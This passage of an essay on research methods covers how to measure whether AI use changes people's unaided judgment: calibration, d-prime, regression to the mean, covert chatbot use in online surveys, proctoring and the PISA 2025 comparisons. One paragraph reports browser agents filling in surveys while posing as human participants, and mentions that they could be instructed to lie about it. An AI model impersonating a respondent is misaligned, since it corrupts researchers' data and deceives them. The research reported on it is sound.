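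A hypothetical radiologist reads 100 X-rays, half of which show a tumour. She gives 50 of them a 90% chance of showing a tumour, and 40 of those do. She gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 10 of those do. The calibration part is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the resolution is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, and the last term is 0.25, so her Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. If she sorted the X-rays the same way but said 99% and 1%, her score would worsen to about 0.20, while her proportion correct would stay at 80%. If a study reported only the Brier score, readers could mistake her greater overconfidence for a loss of diagnostic skill.

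Caplin and colleagues use a simpler measure of calibration, the gap between average confidence and the proportion correct. For the radiologist who says "90%" and "10%", the gap is 90 − 80 = 10 points. But a person who is overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones can still have a gap of zero.

### Distinguishing a stricter threshold from a loss of discrimination

People answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a tumour, can miss a tumour that is there or report one that is not. How often they make each mistake depends on their discrimination, which is how well they can tell patients with tumours from those without, and on their response threshold, which is how much evidence they want before saying yes.

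Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each X-ray gives the reader some amount of evidence for a tumour. The amount varies from one X-ray to the next in a bell curve, and X-rays with a tumour have a higher average than X-rays without. The reader says yes whenever the evidence exceeds the threshold. Discrimination, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate *H* (the share of tumours that the reader reports) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of healthy X-rays on which the reader reports a tumour):

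*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *z* converts a percentage into the corresponding position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The position of the threshold is

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

which is zero when the reader favours neither answer, and positive when the reader is reluctant to say yes.

Suppose a radiology department reads 200 archived X-rays, 100 with a tumour and 100 without. In 2021 it finds 84 of the tumours and raises 16 false alarms. In 2026, on an equally difficult set, it finds 69 tumours and raises 7 false alarms. The department looks much worse in 2026 if it is judged only by its hit rate, the share of tumours it finds.

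For 2021, *z*(84%) is 0.99 and *z*(16%) is −0.99. The threshold is therefore 0.99 standard deviations above the average healthy X-ray and 0.99 below the average X-ray with a tumour, and the two averages are 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98 apart. For 2026, *z*(69%) is 0.50 and *z*(7%) is −1.48, which gives 0.50 + 1.48 = 1.98. So *d*′ is about 2 in both years. The radiologists can tell the X-rays apart as well as before, but they now want more evidence before they report a tumour.

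| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 69% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 7% |
| Discrimination, *d*′ | about 2 | about 2 |
| Threshold, *c* | 0 | 0.49 |
| Proportion correct if half the X-rays show a tumour | 84% | 81% |
| Proportion correct if one in ten does | 84% | 91% |

In the last two rows, the same change in behaviour lowers the proportion correct by 3 points in one set of X-rays and raises it by 7 in another, so this measure can be misleading here. A detection rate, such as the one in the colonoscopy study, counts what doctors found but not their false alarms, so a fall could come from either cause.

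AI use could plausibly change the threshold. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a radiologist reports a condition when the odds of it, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceed the weight they give a false alarm divided by the weight they give a miss. A radiologist who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm will report anything with a probability above 10%. After years of working with an assistant that catches most misses, the same radiologist may come to treat a miss as only four times as bad, which raises the threshold to 20%. If they keep that threshold when working without the assistant, their hit rate will fall even though they still see as much in the X-ray.

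This distinction makes no difference to patients whose tumours are missed, but it does affect the remedy. A department with a strict threshold may need only feedback and new instructions, whereas one that has become worse at telling tumours from healthy tissue needs practice.

With 100 X-rays of each kind in each year, the difference between two values of *d*′ has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6, so the equal values in the example do not rule out a moderate loss. The formula for *d*′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, *d*′ can change when only the threshold has moved. Researchers who collect probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers can avoid this assumption by calculating the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a tumour gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen one without. Caplin and colleagues checked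 that their results held with AUC.

### Why people must be able to say "I don't know"

Doctors can order another scan and analysts can say that the evidence is too thin. A test that forces an answer doesn't measure this part of judgment, and its scores mix knowledge with guesses.

Researchers should report the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers separately, because no single score fairly describes people who withhold different numbers of answers. Suppose one person answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the rest. Another answers all 100 and gets 55 right and 45 wrong. The second person got more right but made three times as many errors.

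Access to AI can greatly reduce the share of answers people withhold. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers gave a random part of each sample access to AI advice, which they had arranged to be almost always wrong. Across the experiments, people without AI withheld 17% to 44% of their answers, and people with AI withheld 1% to 8%. People with AI were also right much less often. When no money was at stake, they were right 9% of the time, compared with 28% for people without AI.

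This result concerns people who had AI at hand. Marcoccia and colleagues did not retest the same people without it, so the experiments do not show that heavy users are less willing to say "I don't know" when they judge alone. The experiments also do not show how much less often people withhold an answer when the AI's advice is usually right.

The experiments are still useful for designing an unaided test because they suggest that small details affect how often people withhold. In the third experiment, which asked for a confidence rating after every answer, people with neither AI nor payment withheld only 17% of the time, compared with 32% to 44% in the other four experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking about confidence encourages guessing, and dropped the question from the next experiment. The samples also differed, so the confidence question may not explain the gap, but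 adding confidence ratings to an old test may change its scores.

Payment can also affect how often people withhold an answer. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding. Under that rule, participants can expect to gain money by answering whenever they are more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer cost three times what a right one earned, they would need to be more than 75% sure. In the fourth experiment, where people saw a reminder of the rule with every question, payment raised the rate of withholding without AI from 32% to 41%. The increases in the other two experiments with payment were smaller and not statistically significant. Two rounds of a test are therefore comparable only if participants work under the same rule and know what it is.

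A separate "I don't know" button also makes answers easier to score. Marcoccia and colleagues used free-text answers, so two of them had to decide by hand which ones counted as withholding. They included blanks and random typing, but not a hesitant "green?". They had planned to check their decisions with two language models, but the models were unreliable at the task. Even with a button, researchers should not assume that every blank means the person was unsure, since Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people gave up more often after losing access to AI.

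### Why ability and change need different items

Many researchers study whether AI affects strong and weak performers differently. If they use the same answers both to sort people by ability and to measure each person's change, they will usually find a difference even if there is none.

If 1,000 radiologists all have a true accuracy of 83% and each reads 100 X-rays, luck alone will spread their scores with a standard deviation of almost 4 points. The top fifth will average about 88% and the bottom fifth about 78%. When they read another 100 X-rays a year later, both groups will average about 83%, because their true accuracy has not changed. If the hospital introduced AI in between, researchers could wrongly conclude that it lowered the top group's accuracy by 5 points and raised the bottom group's by 5. This effect is called regression to the mean. It occurs because researchers who select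 people for extreme scores are partly selecting for good or bad luck, which does not carry over to the next test.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) addresses this problem in a reanalysis of data from the 227 radiologists. Martin tested whether radiologists who are less accurate alone gain more from AI assistance. If he had used the same unaided reading to measure both ability and gain, an unusually poor one would have lowered a radiologist's measured ability and raised the measured gain. Caplin and colleagues had avoided this by measuring ability on one set of photographs and outcomes on another. The radiologists had read too few cases for that, so when Martin analysed a radiologist's gain on one case, he calculated that radiologist's ability from all the other cases.

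With this correction, radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained about 0.3 percentage points less from AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference grew to about 0.7 points, and became significant, when Martin compared radiologists with similar calibration. Both this difference and the average gain, from 90.1% to 90.6%, were small in absolute terms. The difference also depended somewhat on the answer key, falling to about 0.5 points when he used the median of the five specialists' opinions instead of their mean.

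These figures describe performance *with* AI, but the same precaution applies to any study that asks who has declined most. Researchers can use one set of items to sort people into strong and weak performers, and a different set to measure their accuracy before and after. This removes the false link between ability and change, but if each person answers only a few items, the sorting will still be partly random, and a real difference between strong and weak performers will look smaller than it is.

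### Why confidence cannot replace accuracy

Asking people how AI has affected their thinking is much easier than testing them. In April 2026, the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a study by Sarah Baldeo, the head of a consulting firm, in which 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada did work-like tasks with AI. The American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, promoted the study with a press release, and *Time* covered it. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* reports that the study's title mentioned executive function and cognitive harm, but the experiments measured confidence and reliance on AI. They did not measure whether people's answers were correct.

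The study is no longer usable even as evidence about confidence. According to Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026), critics at the University of Bern said the results appeared to be mathematically impossible, and the journal retracted the paper after Baldeo refused to share her data with the editors. Baldeo wrote that the paper did not claim cognitive decline, and also that she could "confidently and firmly" state that generative AI was not destroying people's brains. Even flawless data could not have supported the second statement or its opposite, because the study had no correct answers to compare the confidence ratings with.

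Confidence and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In the third experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, with no money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, while the share of correct answers was 28% without AI and 10% with it. If the researchers had collected only confidence ratings, the results would have looked like a large improvement.

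## Keeping AI out of the test itself

Some participants in a supposedly unaided test will consult a chatbot without saying so, which raises the average score on most tests. Nobody could do this in 2021, so covert AI use raises only recent scores and can make a real decline in unaided judgment look like no change.

### How a few covert users can hide a decline

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, published in Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science, reports an analysis of keystrokes from 928 participants across three studies. All took part between May and July 2025 through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online research. A script flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers checked by hand whether that person could have typed the answer. Despite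 measures to deter cheating, about 9% of participants gave answers consistent with help from AI or another outside source. Those participants outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

If the 9% would otherwise have scored like everyone else, they raised the average by up to

0.09 × 1.5 = 0.135 standard deviations.

That is as large as many of the effects researchers look for. On a test where individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, it is 1.35 points. In the earlier invented example, daily AI users averaged 68% and non-users 71%. If 9% of the daily users had covertly gained 15 points each, their group's average would have been 69.35%, and the gap would have shrunk from 3 points to 1.65. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

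The example assumes that only the daily users cheat. In practice some non-users will too, but there is evidence that heavy users do it more. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked Prolific workers to summarise medical abstracts. The estimated probability that a summary came from AI was about 19 percentage points higher for workers who said they often used ChatGPT in daily life.

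Even if both groups cheat equally often, the measured difference between them shrinks, because someone who hands the task to a chatbot gets the chatbot's score regardless of their own ability. In the keystroke study's simulations, undetected cheating at the observed level reduced effect sizes by 10% and increased the sample size needed by up to 30%.

Researchers cannot correct for covert AI use by subtracting a fixed amount from scores, because people who use AI covertly do not always do better. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran an online survey about drones that included a simple reading-comprehension question. Only 67% of suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the other participants, although the leading chatbots all got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without paying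 attention.

Choosing tasks that AI does badly is at best a temporary solution. According to Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025), language models often scored poorly on tests of quantitative ability until OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, after which employers and teachers could no longer rely on AI doing badly on such tests.

### Why estimates run from 1% to over 80%

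Covert AI use takes two forms. In one, a real participant asks a chatbot some of the questions and pastes or retypes its answers, so the test fails to measure that person's unaided ability. In the other, an agent, meaning software that can operate a web browser by itself, fills in the whole survey while posing as a person. Its answers do not belong in the data, because an agent has no unaided human ability to measure.

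Published estimates differ partly because researchers have counted different things. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that recorded copying and pasting on a page with one open question. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports a search for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports how many respondents on seven platforms failed tests designed to separate agents from humans.

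| Study | Platform and task | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, one open question | Any copying or pasting | 45% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | Prolific, summaries | Text that a classifier attributed to AI | 33–35% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research*, 2025 | Prolific, three studies | Pasting or too few keystrokes, checked by hand | about 9% |
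| Xu and Malkin, 2025 | Prolific, opinion survey | Repeated pasting, or admitting AI use | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin, 2025 | Mechanical Turk, same survey | Same | 84% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence* | Mechanical Turk | Agents, by an automated check | 11–16% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence* | All other platforms | Same | 1% or less |
| *Estimating the threat* | Seven platforms | Failing tests for agents | 6–41% |

The 45% is an upper limit on pasting from AI, since it includes anyone who copied a phrase to look it up. Some of the answers were obviously AI-written, but Rilla and colleagues do not say how many. When they blocked pasting in the main study and added checks for bots, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

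The task explains much of the 33–35%. Summarising a medical abstract is laborious, and a chatbot can do it easily. Veselovsky and colleagues also had not told this group to avoid AI. Xu and Malkin's survey took five minutes and consisted mostly of opinion questions, so participants had less to gain from using AI.

The platform matters even more. Xu and Malkin gave the same survey to about 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with the same entry requirements. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of those participants may have been working together or been the same person. The samples are small, and the 8% on Prolific is only four people, so the true share there could plausibly be between 2% and 19%.

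The two agent studies are harder to reconcile. People can also fail tests meant to detect agents. When the researchers behind the higher estimate gave their tests to people in person, 2.4% failed, and people at home who are barely reading the questions might fail more often. The study behind the lower estimate has a conflict of interest, because Prolific funded it, built its detector and employs two of its authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. In a trial, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by humans. But Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that agents could pass as survey respondents, objects that nobody outside the company can check it. The 2023 summary experiments also had two Prolific employees among their six authors, although the finding that a third of its workers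 used AI does not favor the company.

Both kinds of estimate can be right, since a platform may have few AI agents and many people who paste in AI answers. For a baseline of unaided judgment, pasting is currently the better-documented problem on most platforms.

Job applicants have much more to gain from cheating than survey participants do. In *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments* (Robie, Wingate and colleagues, 2026), fewer than 3% of applicants in 2024 reported using generative AI alone, and up to 19% reported using it together with resources such as search engines. *The "Synthetic Talent" Surge* (2026), a post by one of the researchers, reports that use rose from 3% to 23.3% over the following year. If the later figure includes combined use, the real increase was much smaller.

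Yet in *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool found almost no change in applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test after ChatGPT's release. Deeper Signals, which sells such assessments, says the data covered more than a million applicants over 27 months on each side of the release, so they end around February 2025, when reasoning models were still new. It also says that Dabdoub and Pool credit the test format for the stable scores. Cognitive testing was timed and personality items appeared one at a time, which makes them hard to copy into another program. A flat average could also mean that applicants' unaided ability fell and covert AI use made up the difference.

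### Instructions and honesty questions

The weakest safeguard is to ask people not to use AI. In a second experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 workers to nine combinations of requests and obstacles. They estimated that 27.6% of workers used AI when nothing discouraged it, and 24.0% did when the instructions directly told them not to. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin suspected four people in 50 of using AI, and none after they asked participants to agree to work without it, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

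Threatening consequences may work better. Robie and colleagues found that warnings reduced the number of applicants who said they had used AI. This is weaker evidence that fewer people used it, because a warning also gives those who did a reason to deny it.

Instructions also need to define AI use. In a survey reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a quarter of respondents said they sometimes used AI to answer open-ended questions, most commonly because they needed help expressing their thoughts. They may not consider this cheating, so the instructions should name chatbots, AI search summaries, translation tools and writing tools.

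Instructions not to use AI take almost no effort to add, but they can affect the answers of honest participants. Rilla and colleagues warn that drawing attention to AI can make people self-conscious or suspicious. In the summary experiment, the summaries that the classifier judged to be human contained less essential information when people were directly asked not to use AI. Perhaps people tried less hard, or perhaps the request removed some AI-written summaries that the classifier had missed. Either way, researchers who plan to repeat a test should use the same wording each time.

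A bonus for correct answers encourages effort, but it can also undermine an instruction not to use AI, because it rewards people who look the answers up. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) describes a registered trial with about 4,000 participants that varies basic pay, bonuses, technical obstacles and penalties for AI use. The trial is due to finish at the end of 2026.

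Researchers can also ask participants afterwards whether they used AI, and promise that the answer will not affect their pay. Many who used it will still deny it. Veselovsky and colleagues identified 31 workers as AI users by strict criteria, such as impossibly fast completion, but only 11 of them admitted it. All of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using AI, including those whose pasting suggested otherwise. Participants' answers therefore give at best a lower limit on covert use, and even that is uncertain on a platform where many people click at random.

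Oddly, these two weak measures worked fairly well against agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents attempt their survey a total of 270 times. When the survey asked for answers without AI, the Gemini and Claude agents never completed it in 30 attempts each, and Perplexity's agent completed it in 7 of 30. When agents did complete the survey, they nearly always disclosed in the honesty question that an AI had filled it in. Newer agents may behave differently, and users could give them more elaborate instructions to lie.

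### Blocked pasting and keystroke logs

A web page can prevent participants from copying its questions and pasting in answers. In the experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, this alone reduced estimated AI use from 27.6% to 24.1%, and adding a direct request not to use AI reduced it to 15.8%. Showing the text as an image had a similar effect in 2023, but today's chatbots can read a screenshot.

Xu and Malkin found that blocking pasting on Mechanical Turk produced a different kind of bad data. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation. The keystroke record was missing for 13.7%, which suggests they had disabled the script. Blocking also makes the remaining AI use harder to detect, because pasting is its clearest sign. Xu and Malkin therefore advise researchers to allow pasting and record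 it.

A keystroke log shows whether an answer arrived at the speed and in the manner of typing. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who had copied some of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who had pasted at least once for every open question. Other signals were less useful. Many honest people switch to another browser tab, and suspected AI users took longer over the survey than others, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6, so a check for suspiciously fast answers would have missed them. (The difference in time was not statistically significant.)

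Logs also flag people who did not use AI, such as someone who drafts answers in a word processor. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study* warns that home-made checks of typing speed wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. Logging also reduces participants' privacy. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends recording only the pattern of input, such as typing or pasting, and never sensitive content.

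Both methods were designed for written answers, which is their biggest limitation for measuring accuracy. A participant who clicks "tumour" or "no tumour", or enters a probability of 80%, has nothing to paste. They can photograph the X-ray with a phone, ask a chatbot and click its answer, and the log will show one normal click. A clean keystroke log is therefore weak evidence that a multiple-choice test was unaided. Researchers could ask participants to explain some answers in writing, but that makes the test longer and may change how people think about the questions.

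### Watching people by webcam

Supervision, or proctoring, can in principle detect a phone. Cheating on unsupervised tests was a concern long before chatbots. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments*, by Steger and colleagues (2018), combined 49 studies with 100,434 participants and found that people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher without supervision. The difference was smaller when answers were hard to find on the internet. Using such questions now offers less protection against cheating, because chatbots can answer questions that no web page answers.

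Chan and Ahn (2023) studied nearly 2,000 students at a US university whose exams moved online without supervision in spring 2020, and found that their online scores closely resembled their in-person scores. This supports the use of home exams taken in 2020, but not those taken today, because AI chatbots were not yet widely used in 2020.

In *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, Scherrer, Petry and colleagues (2025) tested webcam supervision after chatbots had become common. They gave a two-and-a-half-hour intelligence test to 226 people in Germany recruited through Prolific. Those who agreed to a webcam were randomly assigned to be recorded or not, and those who declined formed a third group. Supervision had no significant overall effect on scores, and the recordings showed only 4% of participants cheating, mostly by taking notes or photographing the screen.

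This is mildly reassuring about people with little reason to cheat, since everyone received the same payment regardless of score. But with about 75 people per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.135 that covert users could have added in the keystroke study. The researchers also recorded only the webcam, not the screen, so they could easily have missed a chatbot open in another window.

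Remote supervision would be stronger with a screen recording, a second camera behind the participant and a browser that blocks other programs. Each addition makes the test more intrusive, and some people will refuse. Scherrer and colleagues found that people who declined a webcam did worse than the supervised group at thinking of many original ideas. Excluding such people could therefore change the average score even if none of them would have cheated.

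At least one large testing organisation has concluded that remote supervision is no longer secure enough. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students, moved its scheduled exams back to test centres from March 2026, except in countries that have no test centre. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* cites concerns about security as technology evolves, and The Accountant reports that the association had found online exams harder to supervise. People taking a professional exam have far more reason to cheat than paid research participants, so a research team need not reach the same conclusion.

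### Testing people in person

The most secure arrangement is a supervised room with computers the organiser controls and no phones, watches or smart glasses. If the supervisor pays attention, this stops participants from pasting text, using hidden phones or running AI agents. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions with spoken answers as an intermediate option, but these take almost as much staff time. Both are far easier to enforce than the weeks without AI that some trials require.

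In-person testing costs more and changes who takes part. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, accountancy students said there was no test centre in Devon or Cornwall and only one in Northern Ireland, and one student reported a 280-mile round trip. Few people will travel that far just for a research payment. A supervised sample is therefore likely to contain more students and city residents, and fewer people with young children, disabilities or inflexible jobs. Andrew Gordon, the lead author of the Prolific-funded agent study, told Retraction Watch that in-person samples are typically less diverse. His employer sells access to online samples, but the point is widely accepted.

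People who rely heavily on AI may be the least willing to spend an hour being tested without it. If they stay away, the average score under supervision will be higher than the population's true average, and the researchers will have replaced bias from covert AI use with selection bias. Paying participants more, testing at workplaces and sending supervisors to people's homes can all reduce this problem.

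Changing the level of supervision between rounds can also create a false decline. Suppose a team tested people at home in 2019, when some looked up answers, and tests a similar group in a supervised room in 2026. Going by the meta-analysis, the second group could score about 0.20 standard deviations lower even if nobody's judgment had changed.

A team that cannot test everyone in person can randomly assign part of its sample to supervised sessions and compare their scores with those of people tested at home. The difference estimates how much covert AI use raised the home scores, although nerves and unfamiliar equipment also affect it. People should agree to either arrangement before the team assigns them, so that refusals do not bias the comparison. The team needs about 860 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.135 standard deviations.

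### What a report should state

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, proposes a minimum reporting checklist for vulnerable online studies and notes that nobody has independently tested the platforms' countermeasures against people trying to evade them. Readers therefore need more detail than "participants worked without AI." They need to know where people took the test, on whose devices, and who or what monitored them. They also need the dates, the recruitment platform, the exact instructions, the payment rule and any penalty for using AI.

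The team should report how it looked for covert AI use and whether it fixed the criteria before seeing the scores. It should give the number of people flagged and the results both with and without them, because the flagged group will include some honest people and miss some covert users. It should also give the number who refused supervision or dropped out, and whatever it knows about their past use of AI.

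Two more figures would help readers judge how much undetected AI use could matter. The first is the score that a chatbot available at the time gets on the same items. If the chatbot scores no better than the participants, consulting it would have gained them little on average. If it scores far better, as it often will, the report should also give the second figure, which is the amount of covert use that would overturn the conclusion. Suppose that daily users and non-users get equal average scores, and that covert use adds 15 points to a person's score. To hide a 3-point decline among daily users, the share of covert users would have to be 20 percentage points higher among them than among non-users. A gap that large is unlikely in a supervised exam room but quite possible in an unsupervised online test.

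## Comparing AI users with people who do not use it

The easiest way to estimate the unexposed baseline is to give the same unaided test to people who use AI and people who don't. A team can recruit both groups in the same week, needs no records from before AI, and doesn't have to persuade anyone to give AI up. But the team has to assume that the users would have scored like the non-users if they had never used AI. That is doubtful, because people who avoid AI differ from those who use it in ways that can affect their scores. Many non-users have also been exposed to AI indirectly.

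### Who the non-users are

A researcher who compares chatbot users with non-users is partly comparing younger people with older ones. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) reports that 77% of US adults aged 65 and over do not use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. It also reports differences by ethnicity. For example, 54% of White adults do not use chatbots, compared with 29% of Asian adults.

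Pew asked the non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Lack of interest was a reason for 83%, concern about personal information for 79%, and distrust of chatbots' accuracy for 76%. Fewer (55%) said they did not know how to use a chatbot, and 14% thought others would judge them for using one. So most non-users have at least partly chosen not to use AI, and the same attitudes could affect how they judge other things.

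Of these reasons, distrust complicates a study of judgment the most. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answers may also check other claims carefully, and so would have scored well whether or not they used AI. Another person may distrust chatbots because they distrust most sources, including reliable ones. On a test of spotting false news stories, this person would catch most of the false stories but also reject many true ones. In signal detection terms, they have an unusual response threshold but not necessarily better discrimination. Pew's data do not show which kind of distrust is more common among non-users, so researchers cannot tell in advance whether distrust raises or lowers the group's average score.

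People who avoid chatbots to protect their personal information may also refuse a test that records their keystrokes or films them. The non-users who take part would then not be representative of non-users as a whole.

### What standardising by age removes

Age differences are the easiest to deal with because researchers can ask people their age. In an invented example, half of a population is under 50 and half is older. Unaided accuracy is 70% in the younger half and 62% in the older half, and AI has no effect on it. In the younger half, 37% of people do not use AI, compared with 68% in the older half, which are roughly the rates Pew found.

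Of every 200 people, 100 in each half, 63 younger and 32 older people use AI. The users' average is

(63 × 70 + 32 × 62) / 95 = 67.3%.

The non-users are 37 younger and 68 older people, so their average is

(37 × 70 + 68 × 62) / 105 = 64.8%.

The users score 2.5 points higher only because they are younger. A team that compared only the two averages would conclude that AI improves judgment.

To standardise, the team calculates the non-users' accuracy for each age group, then averages these figures using the users' age mix, in which 63 of 95 people are under 50. The result is 67.3%, the same as the users' average, so the gap disappears. The team uses the users' age mix to estimate how *the users* would have scored without AI.

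| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Plain average | Average with the users' age mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 70% | 62% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| Non-users | 70% | 62% | 64.8% | 67.3% |

Standardising can also reveal a decline. If AI use had lowered every user's score by 2 points, the users would average 65.3%, which is half a point above the non-users' plain average but 2 points below the standardised 67.3%.

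Two age groups are too coarse, however. In Pew's data, 58% of people aged 50 to 64 and 77% of those aged 65 and over did not use chatbots. If these two bands are equally large, 57% of the non-users over 50 are at least 65, compared with 35% of the users over 50. If accuracy is 65% in the younger band and 59% in the older one, the non-users over 50 will score 1.3 points lower on average than the users over 50. Standardising with a single "50 and over" group would not remove that difference. The team can use narrower bands, but it needs some non-users in each. The sample of UK undergraduates described earlier contained about 53 non-users. Splitting them by sex and four age bands would leave about seven in each group, so the standardised average would depend heavily on a few people.

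The method also does nothing about differences that nobody measured. Suppose that habitually sceptical people score 4 points higher than others of the same age, and that they make up 60% of non-users but only 30% of users in every age group. Non-users will then score

4 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 1.2 points

higher than users after standardising, even if AI has no effect. A questionnaire about scepticism might help, but only if using AI has not itself changed people's answers. If heavy use makes people less sceptical and therefore less accurate, a team that adjusts for present scepticism will remove part of the harm it is trying to measure. The safest characteristics to adjust for are those that AI use can't have changed, such as age, or schooling completed before 2022.

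### The PISA comparison

The largest comparison of AI users with non-users comes from PISA 2025, which tested more than 760,000 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies. Pupils had to interpret data and weigh evidence in the science test, so it measures some aspects of judgment as well as school knowledge. They also reported how often they used chatbots to summarise set texts, do preliminary research, draft written assignments or, more generally, "to help me learn".

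OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that pupils who did not use AI for the three specific tasks scored around 20 points higher in science on average than those who did, a gap it equates to about a year of schooling. The Star reports a wider gap between pupils who never or almost never drafted texts with AI, who scored 509, and those who did so almost every day, who scored 481. For general help with learning, however, OECD reports that weekly users scored about the same as non-users, while daily users and those who used AI twice a month or less scored lower.

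These comparisons adjust only for socio-economic status, which accounts for just 12% of the variation in science scores within countries, according to OECD's *Executive summary*. The adjustment probably widens the gap, because pupils who used no AI for schoolwork tended to come from poorer families, and poorer pupils usually score lower. Family wealth therefore doesn't explain the non-users' lead, but earlier attainment, motivation or the kind of school they attend still could.

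OECD found that pupils who did not use AI for the specific tasks were more likely to seek help with their learning than infrequent users. Daily users reported more curiosity than less frequent users. Adjusting for socio-economic status does not remove these differences, and they may not all favour the same group.

The scores of infrequent users also suggest a selection effect. For summarising and research, pupils who used AI between once a month and twice a week outscored both daily users and those who used it twice a year or less. If AI use were the main cause of the differences, pupils who had used it once or twice in a year should have scored almost the same as non-users. Such rare use seems unlikely to set a pupil back by several months of schooling. Perhaps some of these pupils do little schoolwork, with or without AI.

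The categories also overlap, since a pupil who never drafts with AI may use it every day for research, and few pupils use it for none of the four purposes. The 28-point gap in the drafting comparison is therefore not a gap between pupils with and without exposure to AI.

OECD says in its report that the results do not necessarily imply that AI use harms performance and "may reflect a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it". It is less careful in its publicity. OECD introduces a video about the results by asking why students who use less AI often achieve better outcomes, and says that higher performers tend to be those who do not use it. The second statement accurately describes a correlation, but readers could easily take it as advice.

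### When weaker performance leads to AI use

A gap in accuracy between users and non-users can also arise because people who find a task hard turn to AI for help. This is reverse causation, where low accuracy leads to AI use rather than AI use leading to low accuracy.

It takes only a modest tendency of this kind to produce a gap as large as PISA's. PISA scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100 points, so the stronger half of pupils averages about 160 points more than the weaker half. Suppose that the two halves average 560 and 400, that AI has no effect on anyone, and that 44% of the stronger pupils and 56% of the weaker ones use it. The users then average

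0.44 × 560 + 0.56 × 400 = 470,

and the non-users average 490. That is a gap of about 20 points with no harm from AI at all.

Schleicher (2026), the OECD's director for education, reports in *PISA 2025* that pupils who believe they can improve their intelligence score 28 points higher than those who do not, after adjustment for socio-economic status. He warns that success may create this belief, since pupils whose efforts succeed have reason to think that effort works. The gap for drafting with AI is also 28 points, and the same caution about cause and effect applies to it.

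Reverse causation can affect comparisons between countries too. Countries where more schools ban mobile phones tend to have lower science scores. The OECD suggests this may be because struggling school systems introduced the bans as a remedy. It also suggests that lower-performing systems may have adopted AI faster to compensate for their weaknesses.

To distinguish the two directions, researchers need to know how well people judged before they started using AI. PISA doesn't provide this information because it tests each pupil only once. Asking people why they use AI is a weak substitute, because someone who says "it saves time" may also find the work difficult.

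### What reaches people who do not use AI

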